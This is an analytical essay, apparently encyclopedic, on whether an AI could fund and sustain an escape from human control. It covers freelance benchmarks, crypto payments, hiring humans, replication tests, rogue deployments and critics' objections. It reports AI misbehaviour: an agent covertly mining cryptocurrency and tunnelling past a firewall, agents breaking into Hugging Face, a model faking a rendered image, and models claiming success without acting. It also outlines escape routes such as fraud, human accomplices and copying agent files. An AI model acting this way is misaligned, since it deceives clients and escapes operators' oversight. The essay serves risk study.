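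A more basic problem is that the index measures performance across 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, while an AI that needs money needs only one trade in which it can reliably satisfy clients. Even the agents of 2025 matched or beat professionals on some audio editing, logos, reports and interactive charts. The index also leaves out some programming, which is among the things language models do best. For example, it excludes the server side of websites because evaluators could not easily judge it in their web-based system. The automation rate in the jobs an AI would choose could therefore be much higher than the overall 16%.

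### Why the earnings are not profit

If Fable 5's successes were of average value, it would have earned 15.8% of $143,991, or about $22,750. In 2025, however, agents' successes were worth less than average. Manus completed six projects, 2.5% of the total, but they were worth only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. That is $287 each, compared with an average of about $600 across all 240 projects. All six agents in the original paper earned less than half of what they would have if their successes had been of average value. If Fable 5's 38 successes were worth $287 each, it would have earned about $10,900.

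That may be too pessimistic for the newer models. The Center for AI Safety found that these models' success rate stays flat or rises slightly on projects that take professionals longer, and those projects presumably tend to pay more, so the true figure could be fairly close to $22,750.

The agent also has to pay for its own computing, including on jobs where it fails. The testers set Fable 5's limit at $150 so that most projects would finish below it. That makes $150 an upper bound, and actual spending was lower. The table shows what would be left under three assumptions about spending. The $75 figure is invented.

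| What the agent attempts | Computing cost | Left over if successes are spread evenly by value | Left over if each success is worth $287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 projects, at $150 each | $36,000 | −$13,250 | −$25,100 |
| All 240 projects, at $75 each | $18,000 | $4,750 | −$7,100 |
| Only the 38 it can do, at $150 each | $5,700 | $17,050 | $5,200 |

With an even spread, an agent that tried every project would break even at a cost of about $95 each, while one that knew in advance which projects it could do would make money even at the full $150. Picking the right projects therefore affects its income more than anything else in the table.

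Current agents seem to be bad at this. The Center for AI Safety says they tend to be too optimistic about their own work, which is why it added the critic. It also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which opened both pieces of work in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. An agent that relied on such a judge to decide what to send out would still disappoint most of its clients. Even if the judge recognised every acceptable project, about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it passed was not good enough to sell, and for Opus 4.8 the figure would be over half.

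Choosing short jobs would not help much either, because a model's chance of success on the index doesn't fall as jobs take humans longer. Models fail at some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, and easily do some that take a person hours.

### Competing with other copies

All these calculations assume that clients will keep paying what they paid human professionals. If Fable 5 can do a $200 job for $20 of computing, so can anyone else who rents Fable 5, including the client. Competition would then push the price towards $20, and an AI working for itself would have no advantage over a person using the same model.

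Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of this effect, which they call "autoflation". For each project they take the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI, and calculate how much less the whole set of projects would cost than when people did all of it:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs)

If AI could do a tenth of the work, by value, at no cost, autoflation would be 10%, and the saving would go to the clients. A rising automation rate is therefore weak evidence of how much money an AI could keep. It could even mean there is less to earn, since a model that has become good at some kind of work competes with others that are just as good.

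Freelance prices already seem to be under some pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models, and clients moved towards the cheaper end of the market. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive.

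An AI looking for work would earn less from each job, but as a newcomer with no history, it would find it slightly easier to get hired by offering a low price. A freelancer's record still matters nearly as much as it did before.

Karnofsky's argument depends on large numbers of AIs, but numbers help less with earning money online than with hacking. A thousand copies can search for a software flaw at once, and only one has to find it. If they all offered to design logos, they would compete with each other for the same clients.

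An AI might escape this problem if it were clearly better than anything its rivals could rent. A developer's strongest unreleased model would have that advantage for a while, and so would the superintelligence in Bostrom's scenario. Such an AI could sell work that nobody else could do, at whatever price clients would pay. But this again assumes that the AI is already far ahead of everyone else.

### Finding clients and keeping them

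The Remote Labor Index doesn't test whether an agent can find a client. Its designers left out teamwork and work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring. The professional who had done each job supplied the brief, which was meant to contain everything an agent needed, and the researchers asked for anything missing. Actual clients often don't know exactly what they want, and a freelancer has to find out. Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar tests were so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

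An AI working as a freelancer would also have to keep getting work despite bad reviews. At an automation rate of 15.8%, about five in six clients would receive work that a reasonable person could refuse. Some would want refunds, and others would complain to the marketplace. The AI could look for clients who don't check work carefully, but that would be closer to fraud than freelancing and would attract attention that an escaped AI would need to avoid.

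One of the July examples shows how this might go wrong. The job was to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from the model. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid, but a builder who opened the model would have seen the problem.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) mentions an agent that decided without prompting to find a job. Dan Botero, head of engineering at Anon, a company that connects AI systems to other services, built the agent. The agent's decision is evidence of motive, but deciding to look for a job takes much less ability than holding one.

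### Being paid

Banks normally check who their customers are, so cryptocurrency looks like an easier route. Axios describes it as a pathway into the economy for AI agents. Software that has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, so it can hold money without a bank account.

Holding the money securely is harder. The operator controls the machine on which an agent runs and can usually read whatever the agent has stored there, including the key to its wallet, and could use that key to take the money. The operator would have to notice the wallet first, but most cryptocurrencies record payments publicly, which gives investigators a trail to follow.

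### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An AI could also try to make money without clients by mining cryptocurrency, which means doing the calculations that maintain a currency's records in exchange for newly issued coins. Mining requires processors and electricity but no portfolio or reviews, and an agent in a data centre already has access to processors and electricity that belong to someone else.

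*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an agent that did this. The team was using reinforcement learning to train a model called ROME to carry out tasks with software tools. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

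The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alarms kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. They compared those times with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic always occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

ROME diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. It also connected one of the servers to an outside computer in a way that can let someone outside get past a firewall. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them. The team responded by tightening the model's restrictions and adding training data meant to prevent such behaviour.

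The paper doesn't report any sum of money from the incident, or say whether the mining produced any coins, whose wallet they would have gone to, or whether ROME could have spent them. If ROME had no wallet of its own, any coins would have gone to someone else. The case shows that an agent started an activity that people use to make money, but not that an AI earned an income.

ROME's motive is also unclear. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to raise their scores, but that explanation fits ROME less well because mining didn't help with its tasks. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training the agent to use tools, which sounds like instrumental convergence, but its account includes no reasoning in which the agent planned to use the money. The firewall data would have looked the same whether the agent was mining to buy more computing power or repeating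 commands it had picked up from examples. METR could say more about the agents at OpenAI because it had transcripts of their reasoning.

ROME left its sandbox when it opened the outside connection, but both ROME and the mining were still running on its developers' servers. This is a serious limit on mining as a way to fund an escape, because mining requires computing power, which is what an escaping AI would need the money to buy. Mining on stolen processors costs the thief little, but it lasts only until the owner notices, and in this case the owner's ordinary firewall detected it. An AI that paid for its own processors would have to mine coins worth more than the processors cost, in competition with every other miner.

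A security system built to deal with human intruders first alerted the researchers, who had not noticed the activity while watching the training. They needed several rounds of alarms to work out that their own model was responsible. An agent whose unauthorised work looked more like ordinary training might have continued for longer.

### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. People list their skills, location and price, and agents can choose among them through a software connection. Agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a joke. One early job offered $100 to someone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign stating that an AI had paid them to hold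 it.

The site may have been a joke, but people signed up. By the site's own count, 10,000 did so within two days, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the number in July as more than 776,000. Finding work was harder. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that Reece Rogers, a writer at Wired, offered himself at $20 an hour, well under the site's default of $50, and at first heard nothing.

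The best data come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which covers the 303 job advertisements publicly visible on 20 February. The typical job paid $25. The advertisements had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per advertisement.

Advertisers had posted 99 of the 303 advertisements through connections meant for software and the other 204 through the ordinary website. AI agents may have placed fewer than 99, because a person can write a program that posts jobs, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people were behind all 99. The number could also be higher, because an agent can operate a website as a person does. The two accounts that looked most like agents were "Cursor Agent", named after a programming assistant, which offered parts of a larger task, and "Clawdia", which requested an urgent delivery. Applicants had no reliable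 way to tell whether an advertiser was an agent, since the site's records labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human, including all 99 that used the software connections.

There is even less evidence that the work got done. Advertisers had marked 37 of the jobs as completed, but the site's records showed that nobody had been hired for 35 of them. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof. The advertiser never accepted the application or paid.

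Many people in this market were willing to work, but few were hiring. An AI with money would therefore probably have no trouble finding people to do small jobs for an employer they knew nothing about, which supports one part of the escape argument. At $25 each, $22,750 would pay for 910 jobs.

Hired workers also see less than the programmers Mythos 5 tried to deceive, who could read its code. Someone hired to deliver a parcel sees only the parcel and may be unable to tell what the delivery is for. A marketplace can judge this better because it has access to every advertisement and handles the payments. Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven simple screening rules to the advertisements and flagged 52, with only one false alarm. The site used no such rules at the time.

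An AI might also hire people to do work it can't do. It could accept a $200 job, pay a human $150 to do it, and keep the difference. This would get around the low automation rate, and human agencies make a living this way. But the AI would be a middleman without a reputation, and it would have to judge whether the human's work was good enough, a skill the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index lacked.

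Nearly everything known about AI agents hiring people comes from agents that spend someone else's money. JURIST notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or developer, who pays the bills and can stop paying them. The agent in the TaskRabbit test had a researcher's debit card. Spending money that someone else provides is much easier than earning it, and an operator can stop the spending by cancelling the card.

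## Turning money into computing power that nobody can switch off

An AI with plenty of money and a hundred hired helpers would still stop running when its developer shut it down, unless it had already used the money or the helpers to get access to computers it could run on outside the developer's control. It would then have to keep that access.

Every computer has an owner who can switch it off. The last step of the escape argument therefore requires that the people who want to stop the AI either don't know which machines it is using or can't get them all shut down before it starts up on others.

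### Copied weights and bought access

An AI could survive a shutdown if a copy of its weights were running on someone else's computers. The developer couldn't switch that copy off, and the copy would need nothing more from the developer. But somebody would have to get the weights, a very large file, out of a guarded data centre, and the copy would need powerful machines for as long as it ran.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can take them back once thousands of people have saved copies. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal anything from its developer, so its only difficulties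 are paying for computers and keeping them.

An agent could instead keep paying for access to a model that stays where it is. Many agents already run as a program on an ordinary server that sends each question to a model in a company's data centre, and the company charges for the answers. These agents differ from one another mostly in a few text files that hold their instructions and notes. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) puts these files at about 50 kilobytes for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular early in 2026. A one-terabyte file of weights is about 20 million times larger. An agent that copied its text files to another server could carry on there as long as somebody paid for the server and the model.

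The agent's former owner might then be unable to stop it, but the company that runs its model could still refuse to serve it. The agent might switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that many companies offer, so that no single supplier could stop it. But if the new model were weaker, the agent might no longer be able to do the work that paid its bills.

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents of this kind are much less dangerous than models that copy their own weights, but are likely to appear sooner because copying a few files takes little skill. It compares them to computer viruses, which make people lose money, time and trust but don't threaten civilisation.

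### The 2023 definition

Kinniment and colleagues, of the team that became METR, proposed a way to measure all this in 2023. They coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for what an AI can do if it manages all of the following by itself:

- make money, whether by honest work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
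- notice when a plan is failing and try a different one.

The definition does not require the AI to get its weights away from its developer, because the team wanted to know how much harm an AI could do if a person had already leaked or stolen them. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to escape. An AI that fell well short of the definition would be unlikely to support itself even after a thief had released it.

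Kinniment and colleagues made their 12 tasks easier than surviving in the outside world, so it was reassuring when agents failed them, though passing would have been little evidence that an agent could survive there. The agents tested in 2023 completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not recover when something went wrong. The team warned that these results could not rule out autonomous replication by the next generation of models.

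### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, splits the problem into four areas: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping it running there outside human control. It has 20 families of tasks, some with versions of different difficulty. The institute's announcement gives two counts of individual tasks, 86 and 65. The tests run in a sandbox and, where possible, use simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud companies.

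The institute tested seven models. The best scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. These scores use a measure called pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. It is a generous measure. If each attempt at a task has only a 6.7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the model still passes half the time:

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

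Whether an AI would get ten attempts depends on the step. It can fill in a form again after a mistake, but a failed attempt to take the weights might set off an alarm and prevent another.

Models did best on tasks with clear steps, such as navigating a computing provider's website, renting a suitable machine and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They were much weaker at getting model weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running.

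According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do each of them separately might still fail at the whole sequence. The first inference is a little uncertain, because some models failed without really trying. Some reported success without taking any action. Others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. A low score can therefore mean that a model was unwilling, and a less scrupulous model with the same skills would do better.

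### Identity checks

No model passed RepliBench's identity check, a simple simulation of the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that banks run. The model had to pass as a person who did not exist, since an AI has no legal identity for a bank to verify. Because models failed even this simple check, the institute concluded that they would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system without human help.

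Image generators had improved since the institute ran these tests, and it predicted that later models would do substantially better. A check that relies on pictures alone may already be a poor defence. But a bank can also compare a customer's details with official records and monitor how the account is used, and neither depends on spotting a forgery.

An accomplice with a real identity would get around the check more simply. Helpers therefore matter to the escape argument even apart from their labour, because a person can open an account and an AI can't. But whoever holds the account could keep the money, stop paying for the computers or go to the police. An AI that relied on one accomplice would be out of its developer's control, but the accomplice could still switch it off.

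### Scores since 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 RepliBench task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

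Those scores are more than a year old, and the AI Security Institute had published no newer ones by late November 2026. But in May it reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. The best models of December 2026 would therefore probably do better on RepliBench than those of mid-2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have replicated themselves in experiments, but notes that an AI acting on its own initiative would face more barriers than one that a person released deliberately.

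METR's assessments have also become less reassuring. It judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, to be a low-risk, incremental improvement in terms of rogue replication. METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 42 minutes, which is far short of running a business unattended for months. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the assessment before METR could publish it.

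A few months later, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected agents to become substantially better at this within months.

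The companies had no right to approve this report, but they could have withdrawn at any earlier point without METR disclosing it. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

A rogue deployment of this kind falls short of independent operation, but the developer can stop it only after learning that it is there. An agent hidden inside the company that made it needs no income, faces no identity check and doesn't have to get its weights past any defences. This looks like an easier way to avoid being switched off than earning money online, at least for a while. Such a deployment might start from accounts like the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI had to remove in July, after METR's assessment.

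### METR's rogue populations

METR considered what might happen outside a company in a November 2024 analysis, which Longterm Wiki summarises and partly reproduces. METR noted that 27 nations at that year's AI Seoul Summit had included autonomous replication among the abilities that could pose severe risks without safeguards.

METR analysed agents that no person or organisation controls and concluded that there "don't seem to be decisive barriers" to such agents multiplying until they could do as much as thousands or millions of people. Its researchers at first expected money to be a serious obstacle, but changed their minds after looking at the proceeds of crime, especially business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. METR calculated that agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of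 that market.

That figure holds only if agents could win a twentieth of the money from the criminals who already commit this fraud. The estimate covers how much the fraud brings in, not whether agents could take that share. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the modest freelance earnings implied by the Remote Labor Index as a ceiling, because an AI willing to steal would not need satisfied clients.

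The researchers had also expected agents without legal standing to have trouble getting enough processors, but again decided that there were many ways around the problem. They thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to find and shut down hidden groups of computers run by agents with expert hacking skills. According to Longterm Wiki, they disagreed about whether minimally capable agents were likely to reach a dangerous scale, meaning computing power equal to more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI.

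A population of agents could last much longer than any one of its members. Suppose the authorities shut down a tenth of the copies every month. The population would still grow if the surviving copies could pay for more new ones than the authorities shut down. To stop it, the authorities would have to shut down copies faster than the others could replace them, which is easiest when there are only a few.

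### Who could shut such an operation down

Sceptics in the AI safety field doubt that a population would get that far. Rogue agents would operate at the fringes of society while people worked to detect them and shut them down. Once they spent large amounts of money, they would have to fool the police as well. They would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power, or become obsolete. The sceptics think a superintelligence might manage this, but that it is a poor plan for an AI of roughly human ability. They worry more about untrustworthy models that people deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks.

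The point about obsolescence applies better to taking over the world than to causing trouble. An old model could keep defrauding people after better ones appeared, as old computer viruses still do damage. But its victims and their banks would also have those better models.

How easily anyone could stop an agent depends partly on what it has to buy. An agent that pays for access to a model needs a model provider, a hosting company and a payment company, and *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that any of these could cut it off. It recommends that they plan for this. For example, hosting companies could look for servers that call AI models unusually often, and payment companies could require stricter identity checks when a customer appears to be an agent. An agent running on copied weights would not need a model provider, but it would need far more computing power of its own, which costs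 more and is harder to hide.

People have to notice an agent before they can cut it off, and a single agent that harms nobody looks much like any other small program on a rented server. METR's income estimate, however, assumes fraud on a huge scale, and victims of fraud complain to their banks and the police. A few agents with low expenses might stay hidden for a long time, but a population earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year would be hard to hide, because investigators would have a great many payments to trace.

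Finding an operation doesn't always end it. In 2021, police agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in a joint action against Emotet, a family of malicious software, but it was spreading again within a year. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives this example, which shows that one raid may not be enough. However, Emotet was run by human criminals, who had identities, contacts and experience that a rogue AI would lack.

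### Whether it has happened

No AI is known to have operated independently for a sustained period. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developers' servers. In the replication experiments, researchers supplied the goal and the environment. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself.

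The least clear cases involve agents like OpenClaw, whose owners have sometimes given them a server, a means of payment and very little supervision. Early in 2026, many of these agents appeared to be talking to each other on a social network called Moltbook, but outsiders struggled to tell which posts people had faked or prompted. *Personality Self-Replicators* also describes Moltbunker, a project that advertised a network where agents could copy themselves and run without a central gatekeeper, but judges that it was probably a cryptocurrency scam. Some agents seem to have earned money, though it is hard to separate their results from hype. An agent whose owner has forgotten about it may run until the credit card expires, but the owner could still shut it down if they remembered it.

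The reason there has been no confirmed case is disputed. In 2025 the AI Security Institute suggested that the main barrier might be models' lack of ability rather than lack of motivation, since models in some experiments had tried to copy their weights out of their developers' control. This explanation fits the agents at OpenAI in July 2026 less well. They were skilled enough to take over other organisations' servers, yet some willingly ended their own runs to help the others, and none is known to have tried to take its weights with it.

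The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against large operations than against small ones. A population of agents funded by large-scale fraud would be hard to miss, but a single agent running on a cheap server and paying a model provider for access like any other customer might go unnoticed.

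## Why critics call the assumed abilities unwarranted

Critics objected to the escape argument long before anyone could test it. They thought its proponents imagined a machine with every ability that escape requires, then presented the escape as a discovery about AI. Some also asked why such a machine would arrive suddenly or want to escape.

### What "superintelligent" can mean

In a talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski complained that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, fluency in language or accurate prediction, depending on the context. He argued that because we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, we don't know whether it is a quantity that anything could have much more of.

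Because the word "superintelligence" is vague, an argument that uses it can assume abilities without anyone noticing. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observe that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. If a guard turned down an AI that supposedly had Bostrom's "superpower" of social manipulation, a defender of the argument could reply that the AI was evidently not superintelligent. The defender could give the same reply after any failed test, so no result could count against the claim.

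Cegłowski doesn't spell out that step, but he calls AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He contrasts it with the worry at Los Alamos in 1945 that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists there understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it would not. Nobody has a comparable theory of minds, which is a good reason to distrust both confident predictions of escape and claims, made without testing, that a particular system certainly could not get out.

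Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, doubts that there is a single scale of intelligence on which AI could surpass humans. Kelly (2017) points out that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and that calculators are already better than people at arithmetic. He expects many kinds of machine minds that are better than human minds in some ways and worse in others. In his view, engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that could do everything would not be especially good at any of it.

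*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the trade-offs we know from evolved brains need not limit artificial ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the objection that intelligence has no single definition by citing a satirical 2017 paper in which Ben Garfinkel and his co-authors "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size has no single definition either, so whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on what you measure, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than both. Comparing intelligence may likewise be hopeless in close cases but easy in extreme ones.

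The joke is a good answer to anyone who thinks "more intelligent than a human" is meaningless. It helps the escape argument less, because escape requires particular abilities, and general intelligence may not tell you whether an AI has them, just as a jumbo jet's size doesn't tell you whether it can climb stairs. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* calls Kelly's arguments unconvincing and says machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually. Even if that is right, it doesn't tell us whether an AI could keep a freelance business going or hold on to a bank account.

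The objection that the claim can't be tested is now much weaker when the claim concerns an actual system. Since Cegłowski's talk, researchers have measured how much models shift people's opinions, how many freelance projects they complete and whether they can install copies of themselves. Models have failed some of these tests, so the results can count for or against the argument. The objection still applies to anyone who dismisses every failure by appealing to a future AI with no stated limits.

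Kelly's view that minds are strong at some tasks and weak at others has held up better than some of his other claims. Models that can break into a company's servers still fail at transcribing music. But he wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in machine intelligence, and the UK AI Security Institute has since found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete is doubling every few months. The institute measured only hacking, whereas Kelly wanted a measure of intelligence as a whole. Still, hacking matters more to the escape argument than general intelligence does, and an AI could be dangerously good at hacking while remaining poor at much else.

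### Einstein's cat

Cegłowski separates intelligence from power with the example of Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but he could do nothing if the cat refused. An AI on a server would start in much the same position, because it has no body and would have to talk people into doing what it wants. Einstein, who was physically strong, could have tried force, but then his intelligence would no longer be helping him, and the cat might still resist successfully. Cegłowski's last example is the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which failed when the birds scattered, even though the soldiers had machine guns mounted on trucks.

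These examples are weaker than they first seem. People get unwilling cats to the vet every day, often with food or a closed door, and Australians later did better against emus with bounties and fences. The cleverer side often finds a method, though it may need several attempts. An AI also has an advantage over Hawking, since people understand language and can want what it offers them. The critics are still right that an AI needs suitable means as well as a plan, and that people may control those means.

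Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a more careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They replace "intelligence" with capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

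Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Unlike Bostrom, they think people can stop a highly capable system from gaining dangerous power by giving it access only to what it needs, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit and making its actions reversible. They also expect people who use AI to remain about as capable as AI acting alone in most areas, since people can use the same tools.

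Kelly adds that thinking cannot replace experiments, and he calls the opposite belief "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that biologists have to wait for cells to age. Cegłowski makes a related point that much of what we call human intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. His example is the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor stranded with a few other castaways can't build a boat.

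This objection is strong against an AI that is supposed to cure cancer over a weekend, but weaker against one that is looking for flaws in software. A program can test a guess about a server in seconds and try again, without the delay of growing cells in a lab. An AI with network access can also use existing software and published knowledge. But it still needs cooperation whenever the next step depends on a person who can refuse, such as a client or an accomplice.

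The 2026 break-ins fit this division. OpenAI's agents needed neither money nor a willing human to break into Hugging Face. They needed processors and login details, but didn't have to earn them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, now single out cyberoffence as an urgent risk because its properties let agents carry it out on their own. The gap between capability and power is still wide for earning a living or paying for computers over many months. Agents can produce some work that clients would accept, but nobody has shown one supporting itself on the proceeds.

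Persuasion is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing opinions and professional fundraisers at raising money. These results don't refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly set aside tests in which people stand to lose little. They noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, and the fundraising experiment involved only part of a £1 bonus. The prediction survives largely because an experiment that could refute it would have to put participants at real risk.

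### A sudden jump and defenders who stand still

Bostrom's AI acquires its superpowers before anyone can respond. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance and helped write the satire about oversized machines, thought the classic arguments relied too heavily on this assumption. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described their usual picture as a "brain in a box", in which AI can do rather little until one project suddenly produces a system far ahead of everything else. If progress were gradual, people would first meet weaker systems with similar faults and could study those faults while the damage was still limited. Although he criticised these arguments, he still thought the risks deserved work.

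Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to behave well in minor jobs before businesses gave it important ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself rapidly, replies that its forecasts contain no sudden jump. Exponential growth is continuous, but it can still be dangerously fast. *AI is not normal technology* objects to another part of the critics' reasoning, arguing that AI's effects could arrive gradually without AI being much like earlier technologies.

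Smooth progress keeps us safe only if a warning lasts longer than people need to understand it and act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs six months to fix a problem after it first appears. If the relevant ability doubles every two years, the models will be about 1.2 times as capable by then. If it doubles every two months, they will be eight times as capable. Progress is continuous in both cases, but in the second the fix may be for a system the company no longer uses.

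The evidence from 2026 supports Garfinkel on one point, which is that warnings came before the break-in at Hugging Face, including the attacks on OpenAI's package store. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software repository to which OpenAI's agents tried to upload malicious code. They see the summer's events as support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their tracks. That seems right about the cases we know of, but we can't draw conclusions from them about agents that hid their tracks well.

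Gradual progress gives people a chance to learn, but they may not take it. OpenAI did not make good use of the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

Defenders did respond afterwards, and they had their own AI. Hugging Face told Scientific American that its AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. But Astra took unapproved attack actions still more often than its predecessors in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. It now looks unrealistic to assume that nobody would react, but people could plausibly react too slowly or fix the wrong thing.

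### Why would it want to leave?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. People associate it with a desire for power because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both in humans. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but engineers have no need to give one to a machine.

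Cegłowski argues that an intelligent AI might not be ambitious. His former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, spent his time lying around, smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski suggests that an extremely persuasive AI might use that ability only to get people to bring it brownies. He also doubts that a complex mind could have a goal as simple as making paperclips.

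Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine goals. His answer is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an AI to desire power. The dispute is therefore about whether ordinary tasks would lead an AI to resist control. Russell used his coffee example to argue that they would. In a 2019 online debate, LeCun replied that people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without building in safeguards.

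Pinker and LeCun were right that skilled agents need not care about domination, but the agents at OpenAI left their sandbox without any such motive. Operators therefore can't rely on the absence of a survival drive to keep an agent inside. The objection is much stronger against the idea that an AI would operate independently, since an agent that needs a better test score has no obvious reason to spend years paying for servers.

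Pinker also found it hard to believe that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. LeCun's safeguards depend on a similar confidence in the designers. In 2026, the trouble happened during testing. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that in their original essay they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

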